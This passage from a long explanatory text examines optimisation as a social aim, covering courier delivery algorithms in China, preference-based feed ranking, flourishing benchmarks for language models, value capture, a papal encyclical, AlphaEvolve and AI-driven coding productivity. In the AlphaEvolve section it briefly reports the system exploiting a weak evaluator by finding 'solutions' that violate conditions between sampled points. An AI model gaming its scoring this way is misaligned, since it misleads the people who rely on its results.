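Thresholds can also conflict. If a country has 100 units of clean electricity, but its homes need 70 and its hospitals and schools need 40, it can't meet both needs in full. O'Neill and colleagues describe a hypothetical future in which AI improves health and education but worsens employment, equality and climate change. The Doughnut displays these changes side by side but doesn't show whether to accept them. If the thresholds are non-substitutable, no gain in health can compensate for the lost jobs.

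| Division of the electricity | Homes fall short by | Hospitals and schools fall short by | Thresholds met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes first | 0% | 25% | 1 |
| Hospitals and schools first | 14% | 0% | 1 |
| Equal shortfall | 9% | 9% | 0 |

A planner who wants to meet as many thresholds as possible will reject the equal division, while one who wants to keep the worst shortfall small will choose it. Both need an objective beyond the thresholds to decide, so thresholds are most helpful once a society can meet them all. Based on the figures above, the world cannot yet do that without changing how it produces and shares things.

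Defenders of growth say it got people over the threshold in the past. By the World Bank's count, the number of people in China living on less than $1.90 a day fell by almost 800 million during four decades of rapid growth. In 2021 Max Roser, an economist at Oxford, calculated that giving every country Denmark's average income and relatively equal distribution would require a world economy about five times as large. Post-growth economists reply that they object to growth as a goal for wealthy countries, not poor ones. This answers only part of the criticism, because poor countries sell to rich ones and use medicines and machines developed there.

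The post-growth economists Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan estimated in 2024 that decent living standards for 8.5 billion people would take only about 30% of the resources and energy the world now uses. Their result differs from Roser's because he used the income of a rich country as his standard, while they used a list of basic goods and services and assumed that production could shift towards them. Whether the world needs much more growth therefore depends partly on who defines enough, and partly on whether any government could shift production that way.

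### The couriers' deadline

China has tried to apply the idea to software on a large scale. Its food delivery platforms set a time limit for each order, and a rider who is late may lose pay, get a bad rating or be dismissed. Pekingnology's *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation* reprints part of a 2020 investigation by the magazine *Renwu*, which found that the longest time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. One rider in Shanghai estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could deliver. In 2017, road accidents involving parcel and food couriers in Shanghai killed 9 people and injured 134, with 117 accidents in total, according to Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020).

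A system that learns from past deliveries can make this worse without anyone intending it. When riders run red lights to meet a time limit, the software records their faster times and lowers its estimate of how long the trip takes.

On 26 July 2021, seven Chinese agencies and other national bodies issued guidance on the rights of food delivery riders. It barred platforms from using "the strictest algorithm" to assess riders, according to Xinhua's *Chinese market regulator improves protection of food delivery workers* (2021). The Chinese text told platforms to relax delivery times and to use methods such as *suanfa quzhong*, roughly "taking the middle" of what the algorithm allows, to set reasonable requirements for order numbers, punctuality and time online. After four hours of continuous deliveries, a rider was to get a fatigue warning and no new orders for 20 minutes. TechNode's *China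 vows to improve food delivery labor rights* (2021) notes that such guidance is not legally binding until regulations put it into effect. But Meituan, the leading platform, lost $60 billion in market value in two days, which press reports blamed on the guidance and China's wider pressure on technology companies.

The guidance doesn't specify the middle of what. Suppose ten riders make the same trip in 20, 22, 24 and so on up to 38 minutes. A limit set at the fastest time would make nine of them late. A limit set at the median, 29 minutes, would make five late, and those five would still have a reason to speed. Nine of the ten could meet a limit of 36 minutes. So even a rule against maximising leaves a large choice to the people who write the software.

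That September, Meituan said that it makes four estimates of the delivery time for each order and uses the longest, according to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021). One comes from a machine learning model, and the others account for conditions in the city, the usual length of each step, and the distance. The company was also working on adding time for bad weather and slow restaurants, and on giving customers a range of arrival times instead of an exact minute. Taking the longest estimate helps riders if at least one is realistic, but much less if all four rely on records of deliveries by riders who broke traffic laws. Caixin doubted that the changes would stop the system from sending riders on unsafe routes.

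The Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation says in its *Reply to Proposal No. 0115* (2025) that platforms have since removed orders with implausibly short times or traffic violations from the data their algorithms use, and have replaced exact deadlines with time ranges. These changes were part of a campaign on algorithms that began in late 2024, more than three years after the guidance. By 2026, the shortest time that Shanghai's main platforms used to assess riders on short trips was 30 minutes, according to the regulator's *Reply to Proposal No. 1220* (2026). One rider in the *Renwu* investigation had been given 20 minutes for a one-kilometre trip, including the wait for the food.

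National regulators returned to the subject in December 2025 with a standard that is again recommended, not compulsory. *New rules for food delivery sector* (Cheng, 2025) reports that Meituan, JD and Taobao said they would follow it. Companies have reason to welcome a standard that applies to everyone, since a platform that relaxed its limits alone might lose customers to a faster rival.

All these accounts describe what platforms promised or changed, and most come from the platforms or their regulators. They are reasonable evidence that the rules became less harsh, at least in Shanghai, but they do not show that fewer riders get hurt. Showing that would require comparing accidents per delivery before and after each change, and separating the effect of longer time limits from that of stricter traffic policing, which Shanghai introduced in the same years.

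## Wellbeing, flourishing and dignity as the aim

China's regulators won more time for couriers, but the platforms still use their software mainly to deliver orders quickly. Some critics of such systems would keep the optimisation but give it a better objective, such as the wellbeing of the people the software affects. Others object to treating people and their values as things to maximise, however good the objective.

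### One tutor, several aims

Preference satisfaction means people get what they prefer. Economists usually infer preferences from what people choose (revealed preferences), but researchers can also ask people what they prefer (stated preferences). Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of, and surveys usually measure it by asking people how happy or satisfied they are.

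A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something valuable, such as to read, to stay healthy or to take part in politics. The Indian economist Amartya Sen introduced the idea, and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later listed ten central capabilities. In one of Sen's examples, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only the first could choose to eat. Flourishing is the broadest of these aims. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs a Harvard programme on the subject and calls flourishing "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good".

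Suppose a company builds a maths tutor for a fifteen-year-old who finds algebra hard. Each aim gives the designers a different objective.

| Aim | What the designers might measure | What the tutor would tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preferences | Minutes of use | Offer quick quizzes on things she already knows |
| Stated preferences | Her rating of each session | Help her finish tonight's homework |
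| Wellbeing | Her reported happiness over the year | Keep the work easy enough not to worry her |
| Capability | What she can solve without the tutor | Set harder problems and give fewer hints |
| Flourishing | All of these, plus friendships, character and purpose | Sometimes send her off to study with friends |

If the aim is capability, an AI tutor would teach a girl algebra even if she never used it, because knowing it would keep open the option of a science course. Sen also worried that people who have little come to expect no more than that. If everyone has told this girl that maths is for boys, she may not want to learn it, and a tutor that only satisfies her preferences has no reason to press her. The other aims can justify pressing her, but they also allow the tutor to override what she wants.

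### Ranking a feed by what people say they want

Social media companies have mostly relied on revealed preferences. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted.

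In February 2023 the team recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each user while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like each one. Comparing the algorithm's picks with the newest tweets helped separate its effect from people's own choice of whom to follow. The team had registered this part of the analysis in advance.

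The table shows how the engagement ranking differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers varied in the chronological timeline.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| How warmly readers felt towards their own opponents | −0.17 |
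| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. So the algorithm satisfied revealed preferences, but readers valued the posts it chose barely more overall, and they valued the political ones less.

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the roughly 20 tweets each user had already judged. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the timeline. This timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking. But almost all the fall in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the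 other side were about as common in both rankings. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two rankings.

Ranking by stated preferences may therefore shield people from their opponents without making them any less hostile. If a platform wants citizens to understand one another, it has to add that aim itself. Milli and colleagues tried a mild way of doing this by putting the less hostile tweets first, instead of choosing at random, when a user had given several the same score. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. Ties are common with only three scores, so even an aim used just to break them can have a large effect.

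Nobody used the third timeline as a live feed. The engagement algorithm had picked about half of its tweets, so polite tweets from opponents may have been scarce. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The effects on attitudes may also fade. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues cite, found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on political hostility over periods of up to three months. The study gives stronger evidence that people's clicks differ from their considered wishes than that a new ranking would reduce political hostility.

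### What a preference leaves out

Developers also train language models on people's preferences between answers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes this approach as still dominant, and criticises current methods for treating preferences as static and the same for everyone. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) challenge four assumptions behind the approach. Two are that people act more or less to satisfy their preferences, and that a rational agent maximises expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results. The other two are that an AI serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that an AI serving many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

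To infer preferences from choices, researchers often assume that

probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × U)

where U is the option's value to the person, ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 1 and a quiz is worth one unit more to the girl than a hard problem, she will pick the quiz 73% of the time. If β is 3, she will pick it 95% of the time.

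This formula treats mistakes as random, but people make systematic ones. The girl may pick quizzes because they come first on the screen. Her choices alone don't even show that she is trying to get what she wants, since someone with the opposite preferences who tried to get what they least wanted would make the same choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Software could then give more weight to choices that someone has thought about for longer.

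A deeper problem with preferences, which better inference would not solve, is that they don't include the reasons behind them. Two students may prefer the same explanation of fractions, one because it is clear and the other because it is short. A tutor that knows only this preference cannot tell what either student would want when it explains probability. Preferences also change. A student who wants the answers at fifteen may wish at eighteen that the tutor had made her work, and an instruction to satisfy her preferences doesn't specify which ones.

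Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore model a decision in three steps. People evaluate the options by separate standards, such as honesty or helpfulness, then weigh the results against one another as far as they can, and finally choose. The second step may leave some options unranked, as with the careers in law and music that Ruth Chang describes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend that AI systems follow standards that suit their social role, and that everyone with a stake help to negotiate those standards. For example, a good tutor does not write a pupil's essay, even if the pupil would prefer it.

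Economists reply that they can "launder" preferences by correcting them for bias or leaving out choices people make under the influence of addiction. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that every such correction relies on a value from outside the theory. To set aside an addict's choices, an economist needs some idea of what a healthy choice is. A defender could instead count only what people choose when they are calm and well informed. This reduces the problem, but someone must still decide how calm and how well informed people need to be.

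The best argument for preferences is that they leave the decision with the person whose life it is. Role standards give up part of this advantage. Parents, teachers and pupils may disagree about what a good tutor does, and if they never negotiate, the company will decide for them. This loss is smaller than it may seem, though, because human teachers already work to standards their pupils did not choose.

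### Scoring flourishing

Hilliard and colleagues tried to measure directly how well AI systems support flourishing. They put 1,229 questions to 28 language models and scored the answers in seven areas: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72 out of 100 overall, 88 for finances and 43 for faith. No model reached 90 in every area, a threshold the researchers admit is somewhat arbitrary.

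The overall score is a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven scores and takes the seventh root, so weak areas count for more. Raising o3's faith score by ten points would add about 2 points to its total, while raising its finances score by ten would add about 1. Strength in one area can still partly mask weakness in another, although the researchers say the geometric mean prevents this. If o3's faith score fell to 33, raising its meaning score from 66 to 86 would restore the total.

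A high score is also weak evidence that a system improves anyone's life. More than three quarters of the questions have a fixed right answer, and many of the health questions come from tests of anatomy, nutrition and medicine. Other AI models, acting as experts, judged the remaining answers. Nobody tracked whether people who use these systems became healthier or made friends.

The choice of areas also affects the score. VanderWeele's framework includes things that nearly everyone wants for their own sake, plus financial stability because it helps sustain them. He treats a religious community as one path to flourishing but not a component of it. The benchmark's makers, most of whom worked for the technology company Gloo or its partners, added faith as a seventh area. Without the faith area, o3's score would be 78.

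In a later version, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) scored 20 models by both general and Christian criteria. Scores were about 17 points lower by the Christian criteria, and 31 points lower for faith. The researchers conclude that the models default to a secular outlook that stresses individual autonomy and avoids religious commitments, and they blame developers' training objectives. But the study compared criteria, not ways of training, so it cannot establish the cause. Buddhist or humanist criteria might also lower the scores. The result does show that a model can support flourishing well by one standard and much less well by another.

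This makes flourishing a risky aim for a system that millions of people use. A tutor that followed the Christian criteria would press a view of life on children whose families reject it. Skytland and colleagues think present models already treat Christians in a similar way. Nussbaum's answer is that governments should secure capabilities and leave people free not to use them. For example, a state can protect the freedom to worship without requiring anyone to worship or deciding whether worship is part of a good life.

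Her answer works less well for children, because a tutor has to teach them something before they can choose whether to use it. A list of capabilities is also not neutral, because it conflicts with the wishes of a community that wants girls to learn less than boys. Most people would accept that conflict for the girls' sake, but they would then be defending a particular view of what people need.

### When people adopt the score

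The girl may also change in response to whatever the tutor measures. In *Value Capture*, the American philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes two friends of a relative who wore step counters on a European holiday. They skipped the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goal. He doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

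Nguyen calls this value capture. A person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still forming. In their surroundings, they then encounter a simpler version of one of those values, often a number. That version comes to dominate their decisions, though they haven't adapted it to their own circumstances. By contrast, someone who counts her steps for three months, asks whether she feels better, and stops if she doesn't is using the number as a tool and still decides her own aim.

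His main evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News & World Report* began to rank the schools, applicants had to ask what kind of lawyer they wanted to be, since some schools specialised in research and others in business or in serving poor communities. Afterwards, most applicants wanted to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Many schools also gave up their special missions, but Nguyen thinks they may only have been responding to incentives, because a school that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants. The change in the applicants seems deeper to him.

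Value capture is worse than Goodhart's law in one respect. If a school's test scores rise while its teaching gets worse, teachers who still care about teaching can object, but if the teachers have all come to care only about the scores, none of them will notice the decline. Nguyen also thinks people lose something valuable when they stop working out for themselves what their values require, even if they agreed to the measure and it motivates them.

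That last point is open to dispute. Some people want to exercise but never manage it until a device counts their steps, and a crude goal may serve them better than a subtle one they don't act on. Nguyen accepts that the trade-off is sometimes worthwhile. His definition also covers only people who adopt a measure unmodified, so a measure's popularity doesn't prove that it has captured anyone's values.

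A better measure can also become a goal in itself. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income, and Sen helped design it as an alternative to judging countries by income alone. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose work Nguyen cites, the index came with a long report and a clear warning that it grossly oversimplified the quality of life. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to rise in the ranking, although no reward depended on it. An index of wellbeing is probably a better proxy than income, but a government that uses one still needs people to ask from time to time whether lives have improved or worsened in ways the index misses.

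### Persons and the technocratic paradigm

So far the disagreement has been about which objective to choose. Pope Leo XIV raises a more basic objection in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal letter of Catholic teaching. He takes the term "technocratic paradigm" from his predecessor Francis, who used it for the tendency to let efficiency, control and profit alone shape personal, social and economic decisions.

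Leo XIV does not reject technology. He calls technological progress valuable in itself and says that AI's gains in efficiency are clear. He objects to making efficiency the ultimate measure of value, because people then come to see themselves "as a project to be optimized rather than as persons". He supports this with Christian teaching, but readers of any faith or none can assess the central argument:

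1. Every person has a worth that does not depend on what he or she produces.
2. Efficiency compares output with input, so it can rank people only by what they produce or what they cost.
3. Efficiency therefore cannot be the ultimate measure of a person, although it can help people to choose means.

Leo XIV bases the first premise on the belief that God made human beings in his image. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant based a similar premise on people's capacity to reason, and many supporters of human rights accept it without agreeing on any basis. The argument is sound if one accepts that premise, but it does not rule out utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing, because utilitarians also think that a disabled child who will never work counts as much as anyone else. To rule it out, the argument needs a stronger premise, such as Kant's claim that persons have dignity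 and not a price. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, but on Kant's view nothing is equivalent to a person, so gains to others do not simply cancel what one person loses.

Leo XIV also argues that it is always a mistake to make one dimension of life absolute. Intelligence can crowd out affection and commitment, much as a species that spreads at the expense of others upsets an ecosystem. This agrees with the mathematical result that optimisers tend to deplete whatever their objective omits. His argument is a good one against a narrow objective, but it would not count against an objective that included everything of value, though it is unclear whether anyone could write one.

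His other two points concern the people who build AI. He holds that a technical tool is never neutral, because it embodies choices about what to measure, ignore and optimise, so people should judge its design as well as its use. The feed and the tutor are good examples. He also thinks that making AI more moral is not enough if a few people determine its morality. Accepting this requires only the beliefs that people reasonably disagree about how to live and that they should have a say in rules that shape their lives. The argument applies to companies whether they follow secular or Christian standards, and Leo XIV himself wants AI to be open to the plurality of human cultures.

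### Goods that optimisation may destroy

The anthropologist Sonja Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, makes a similar case about values. She accepts that optimisation works well for planning routes, running logistics and allocating resources. But she doubts that anyone can infer people's values from their behaviour and turn them into numbers without distortion, or that the numbers would capture what matters. Her most distinctive claim is that even well-defined values are poor targets for optimisation.

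People do not always want more of a good thing, but optimisation can also aim for the right amount. Courage, for example, means responding rightly to a danger rather than taking the greatest possible risk. If the right amount is *a*, designers can maximise −(x − a)², which is highest when x equals *a* and falls on either side. Finding *a* is harder, because the right amount of courage differs with every person and every danger.

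Her argument about friendship is more difficult to answer:

1. Some goods exist only when people value them for their own sake. A friendship that someone keeps up for its usefulness is not really a friendship.
2. Someone who chooses friends to raise a score values them for the score.
3. So a person who optimises friendship in this way destroys what the score was supposed to measure.

Gifts may work similarly. Schmer-Galunder cites the French anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who studied societies in which people must return a gift, but only after some time. Returning it at once turns the gift into a trade, and software that removed the delay to save time would do the same.

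The conclusion applies to people's motives, so it leaves room for planning. In 1984 the American philosopher Peter Railton described a man who loves his wife for her own sake, but who would live differently if his way of life stopped doing good overall. Town planners can do something similar when they build a park to help people make friends. They can compare costs and sites as efficiently as they like, provided that the people in the park don't choose their companions by a score. An app that rated each friendship every evening would be more likely than the park to make people choose that way.

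Schmer-Galunder's last reason is that a society that optimises for one idea of flourishing has decided what a human life is for while people are still arguing about it. But designers can revise an objective, and a society without an explicit one also favours some ways of life over others. Her warning is strongest where the objective is hard to revise, for example if children grow up with software that, like the tax system that learns, shapes what the people who will later judge it want.

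### Dividing scarce care

Leo XIV writes that the quality of a civilisation depends on the care it can offer, not on the power of its means. But care takes time, and somebody has to decide who gets it. If a home-care service for old people has 40 staff hours a week and travel takes 10 of them, staff can make 30 one-hour visits. Software that cuts travel to 5 hours by finding better routes would allow 35. Anyone who cares about the five extra people has a reason to want this optimisation. Leo XIV allows for it, saying that technology can support care by helping people to plan and organise.

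Suppose the manager cuts each visit to half an hour instead. Even with the old routes, the staff could make 60 visits, and a report that counted visits would show that output had doubled. If the visits are partly for company, many people have lost some of that company, and the report leaves this out. The service can still pursue efficiency, but dignity is a reason to decide what a visit is for before the manager tries to increase the number of visits.

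If 45 people each want an hour's visit every week and staff can make only 35 visits, a service that values people equally must still decide who goes without. Equal worth rules out choosing people by their past earnings or their usefulness to others. It permits either a rota that gives each person seven visits every nine weeks or a system that gives priority to those in greatest need. The service needs a further principle to choose between these, and it may need software to carry out the choice.

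In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) welcomes Leo XIV's encyclical and agrees that technology is not neutral, but he thinks it stops short of the most important question, which is what AI should be designed to do. In his view, the whole industry is trying to copy human abilities and automate human tasks. He would rather have tools that extend what people can do, such as software that helps teachers tailor lessons to each student.

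The criticism is partly fair. Leo XIV asks people to examine how designers build AI and wants social justice to shape systems from the outset. But he offers tests for judging a technology more than a plan for what to build. An AI tutor that replaces the teacher and one that assists her might both treat pupils with respect and pass most of those tests.

Acemoglu prefers the assistant partly because he thinks human and machine intelligence differ so much that combining them is more productive than using one to copy the other. That argument weakens as machines match more human skills. If software one day taught algebra better and more cheaply than any teacher, he would have to rely on his other arguments, about jobs and the concentration of wealth. Leo XIV could still object that children learn to care for others by living with people who care for them, although a school might answer that most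 children do not learn this in algebra lessons.

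## Which technologies to develop, and how fast

A school can choose between an AI tutor that replaces the teacher and one that assists her only if someone has built both. Companies, universities and governments decide what gets built when they choose which problems to work on. AI now does a growing share of the research, so it matters what automated research does well and what it tends to neglect.

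### Research with a score

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, turns research into optimisation. A language model writes computer programs, and an evaluator, which the user normally supplies, runs each program and scores it. The system returns the better programs to the model, which writes altered versions, and the cycle repeats (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*).

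One example problem is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. Older software adds or removes one line at a time and keeps any change that raises the score. AlphaEvolve usually changes a program that searches for high-scoring networks. Each program runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and receives the score of the best network it finds. One slow call to the language model, which uses a lot of computing, can therefore start a search through millions of networks that uses little computing for each.

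Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. Beating the published record on one easy problem cost a few dollars in language model fees. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a scheduling rule the system found recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. The system also sped up one calculation used in training the Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a 10.4% improvement in a logistics company's delivery routes. It also describes a model for planning electricity grids that now finds workable solutions in more than 88% of cases, up from 14%. All the industrial figures come from Google, which sells access to the system.

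These successes depend heavily on the score. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. A score that counts touching cylinders gives no credit for near misses, so it doesn't guide the search towards a solution. A score based on the distances between the cylinders rises with each small improvement, and it worked better and faster. The system could also exploit weak scores. For example, when an evaluator tested a condition only at sample points, the system could find "solutions" that violated the condition between those points.

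Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, because classic mathematical problems often come with a quantity to maximise. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts could spend many months discovering the constraints and scores that led the software to valid solutions. Deciding what to ask for was a large part of the research, and the experts had to do it themselves.

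Georgiev and colleagues thought AlphaEvolve excelled at finding things already within reach of current mathematics that nobody had had time to look for. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that needed a deep new idea. They were judging one system in 2025, and had already combined it with others that could write and check proofs. Still, their judgement suggests that such tools will be used most on designs that can be scored, because a laboratory that can improve a scoreable design for a few dollars will be tempted to choose that kind of design.

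In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), Bisht, Kumar and colleagues call this temptation the McNamara fallacy, after the American defence secretary who tried to manage the Vietnam War by numbers. People measure what is easy to measure, then treat the rest as unimportant. Their example is the search for solid battery electrolytes, the materials that carry charge inside a battery. Software can generate candidates that conduct ions well, but a useful electrolyte must also stay stable where it meets the electrodes and be possible to manufacture in bulk. Someone has to judge which of these problems is now holding batteries back, but the software is designed as if that judgement had already been made.

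Some evidence suggests that science as a whole is drifting this way. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) used a language model to find AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But AI-assisted work clustered in the areas with the most data. Bisht and colleagues cite the paper's estimates that AI adoption shrank the range of topics by 4.63% and contact between scientists by 22%.

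The gains for individuals may partly reflect who adopts AI, since ambitious scientists in well-funded fields probably adopt it first. The fall in the range of topics is small, at under 5%. It might be worth accepting if the favoured topics were the most useful, but abundant data is a poor sign of usefulness. Rare diseases, for example, have little data because they have few patients.

People can sometimes supply the data that software lacks. Published papers mostly leave out failed experiments, but Bisht and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which researchers trained a model on their own unpublished failures. The model predicted the conditions for making new compounds better than experienced chemists did. Laboratories can therefore widen what software can search, but their researchers first have to see a reason to collect the data.

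### More code, few more products

Research or engineering may succeed by its own measures without benefiting anyone else. Software is the best place to look for this, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records.

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to double their productivity within a year with AI. He measured this by pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at the company. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

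AI did not cause all of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. They are more confident that AI raised output than they are of the amount, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The developers do not seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, since the median request grew from 35 lines to 61.

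By the company's measure, this was good value. Spending on the main AI tool reached $856 per developer in April 2026. If a developer otherwise costs the company $15,000 a month, the cost per request fell from about $708 to $358. But this calculation treats every request as equally valuable, and the study did not measure the value of the added code.

The extra code also meant that each reviewer faced about twice as many requests as before. The share of requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, which is reassuring, but that figure would miss code that works today and is hard to maintain in three years.

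*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the gains from AI tools through to released software, using data on more than 100,000 developers. It compared people who adopted the tools with similar developers a year earlier. Three generations of tools together raised commits, the small saved changes that make up a project, by 180%. The number of projects rose by 50%, and releases, the finished versions made available to users, rose by 30%. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the release figure excludes the newest tools, agents that work alone, because they cannot release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, which is the fairer figure to compare with the 30% rise in releases and is still much larger.

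Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to extra code being a poor substitute for human work such as testing and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that code and human work are needed in nearly fixed proportions. If the two contribute equally to one stage of production, then at that elasticity doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

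The study also covered four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. New apps became more common from 2025, but total use of apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. A larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. People may need more time to discover good ones, and the data exclude software that companies write for their own use, so the benefits could be larger than they look. Still, someone who judged AI's contribution by lines of code would have greatly overestimated it. AI may also remove some of the human bottlenecks later, as it has begun to do in review, but problems that reviewers used to catch might then go unnoticed.

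### Cheaper, so more

Efficiency gains also need not reduce energy use, because people may use the savings to do more. Google DeepMind, for example, describes the computing capacity that AlphaEvolve recovered as a way to complete more tasks on the same machines. The English economist William Stanley Jevons made the same point about coal in 1865. Better steam engines used less coal for the same work, which made steam power cheaper, and Britain burned more coal than before.

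The strength of the rebound effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how much use responds to price. At an elasticity of 1.5, a 1% price cut raises use by about 1.5%. If the energy and price of an AI task both halve, each task needs half as much energy, but the number of tasks is multiplied by 2 raised to the power of the elasticity.

| Elasticity of demand | Tasks (before = 1) | Energy use (before = 1) |
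|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

At 0.5, extra use cancels about two fifths of the energy saving. Above 1, it exceeds the saving, so energy use rises.

The table's figures hold only if the price falls as fast as the energy use, and often it doesn't. If electricity makes up only a fifth of the price, halving the electricity used per task lowers the price by a tenth. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, the number of tasks then rises by just 17% and total energy use falls by 41%. A large rebound from energy efficiency alone requires energy to be a large part of the cost. But AI also gets cheaper for other reasons, such as better chips and smaller models, and this raises demand too.

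According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a standard test fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, a rise of 17%. These figures are consistent with a rebound but don't establish one, because data centres also store files and stream video, new models can do things that no earlier model could do at any price, and nobody knows how much electricity data centres would have used if prices had stayed high.

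O'Neill and colleagues expect that if AI makes the economy grow explosively, the growth will outweigh any improvement in resource efficiency. They may be right, but their prediction depends on growth being that fast. Using more resources is also not necessarily wasteful. In the last row of the table, people get 183% more tasks for 41% more energy, which is worthwhile if the tasks are medical scans but not if they are apps that nobody opens. An energy cap would stop consumption from rising but would not favour the scans over the apps, so people who want the scans need some way to influence what gets built.

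### Tools that complement workers

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, want developers to favour technologies that make human skills more valuable. They imagine two AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One guides an untrained person through every step, until a robot can take over. The other helps a trained mechanic diagnose a fault, suggests tests and generates practice cases. The first tool would make the mechanic's training worthless, even though both could keep planes flying.

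Part of their case is about efficiency. A tool that works alone has to be almost flawless; a robot surgeon, for example, can't fail halfway through an operation. A tool that advises an expert can be useful even if it is often wrong, much as a stethoscope helps a doctor without making the diagnosis. This is a good reason to build assistants first where mistakes are visible and serious. The software company shows the limits of this argument, because it moved much of its reviewing to machines though nobody had shown that they were nearly flawless. A business can tolerate an imperfect machine if its mistakes are hard to see or harm someone else.

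Acemoglu made a stronger argument in earlier work with the economist Pascual Restrepo. They call a technology "so-so" if it replaces workers but barely raises productivity. Suppose a cashier costs a supermarket 32,000 a year, including 6,000 in taxes, and a self-service till costs 29,000. The supermarket saves 3,000 by replacing her. If she can't find another job, the government loses 6,000 in taxes, on top of what she loses herself. A till that cost 5,000 would also replace her, but it would save 27,000, which customers or owners could spend on things that other people make. So automation that is only slightly better than a worker can do the most harm for the least gain, and a manager who looks only at the company's costs will still choose it.

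Defenders of automation often answer that governments can tax the winners and help the losers. Acemoglu thinks four decades of digital automation are evidence against this, since the gains went mostly to those at the top and productivity growth was disappointing. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) argue in *Steering Technological Progress* that the less efficient the safety net is, the more a society gains by influencing which technologies people develop.

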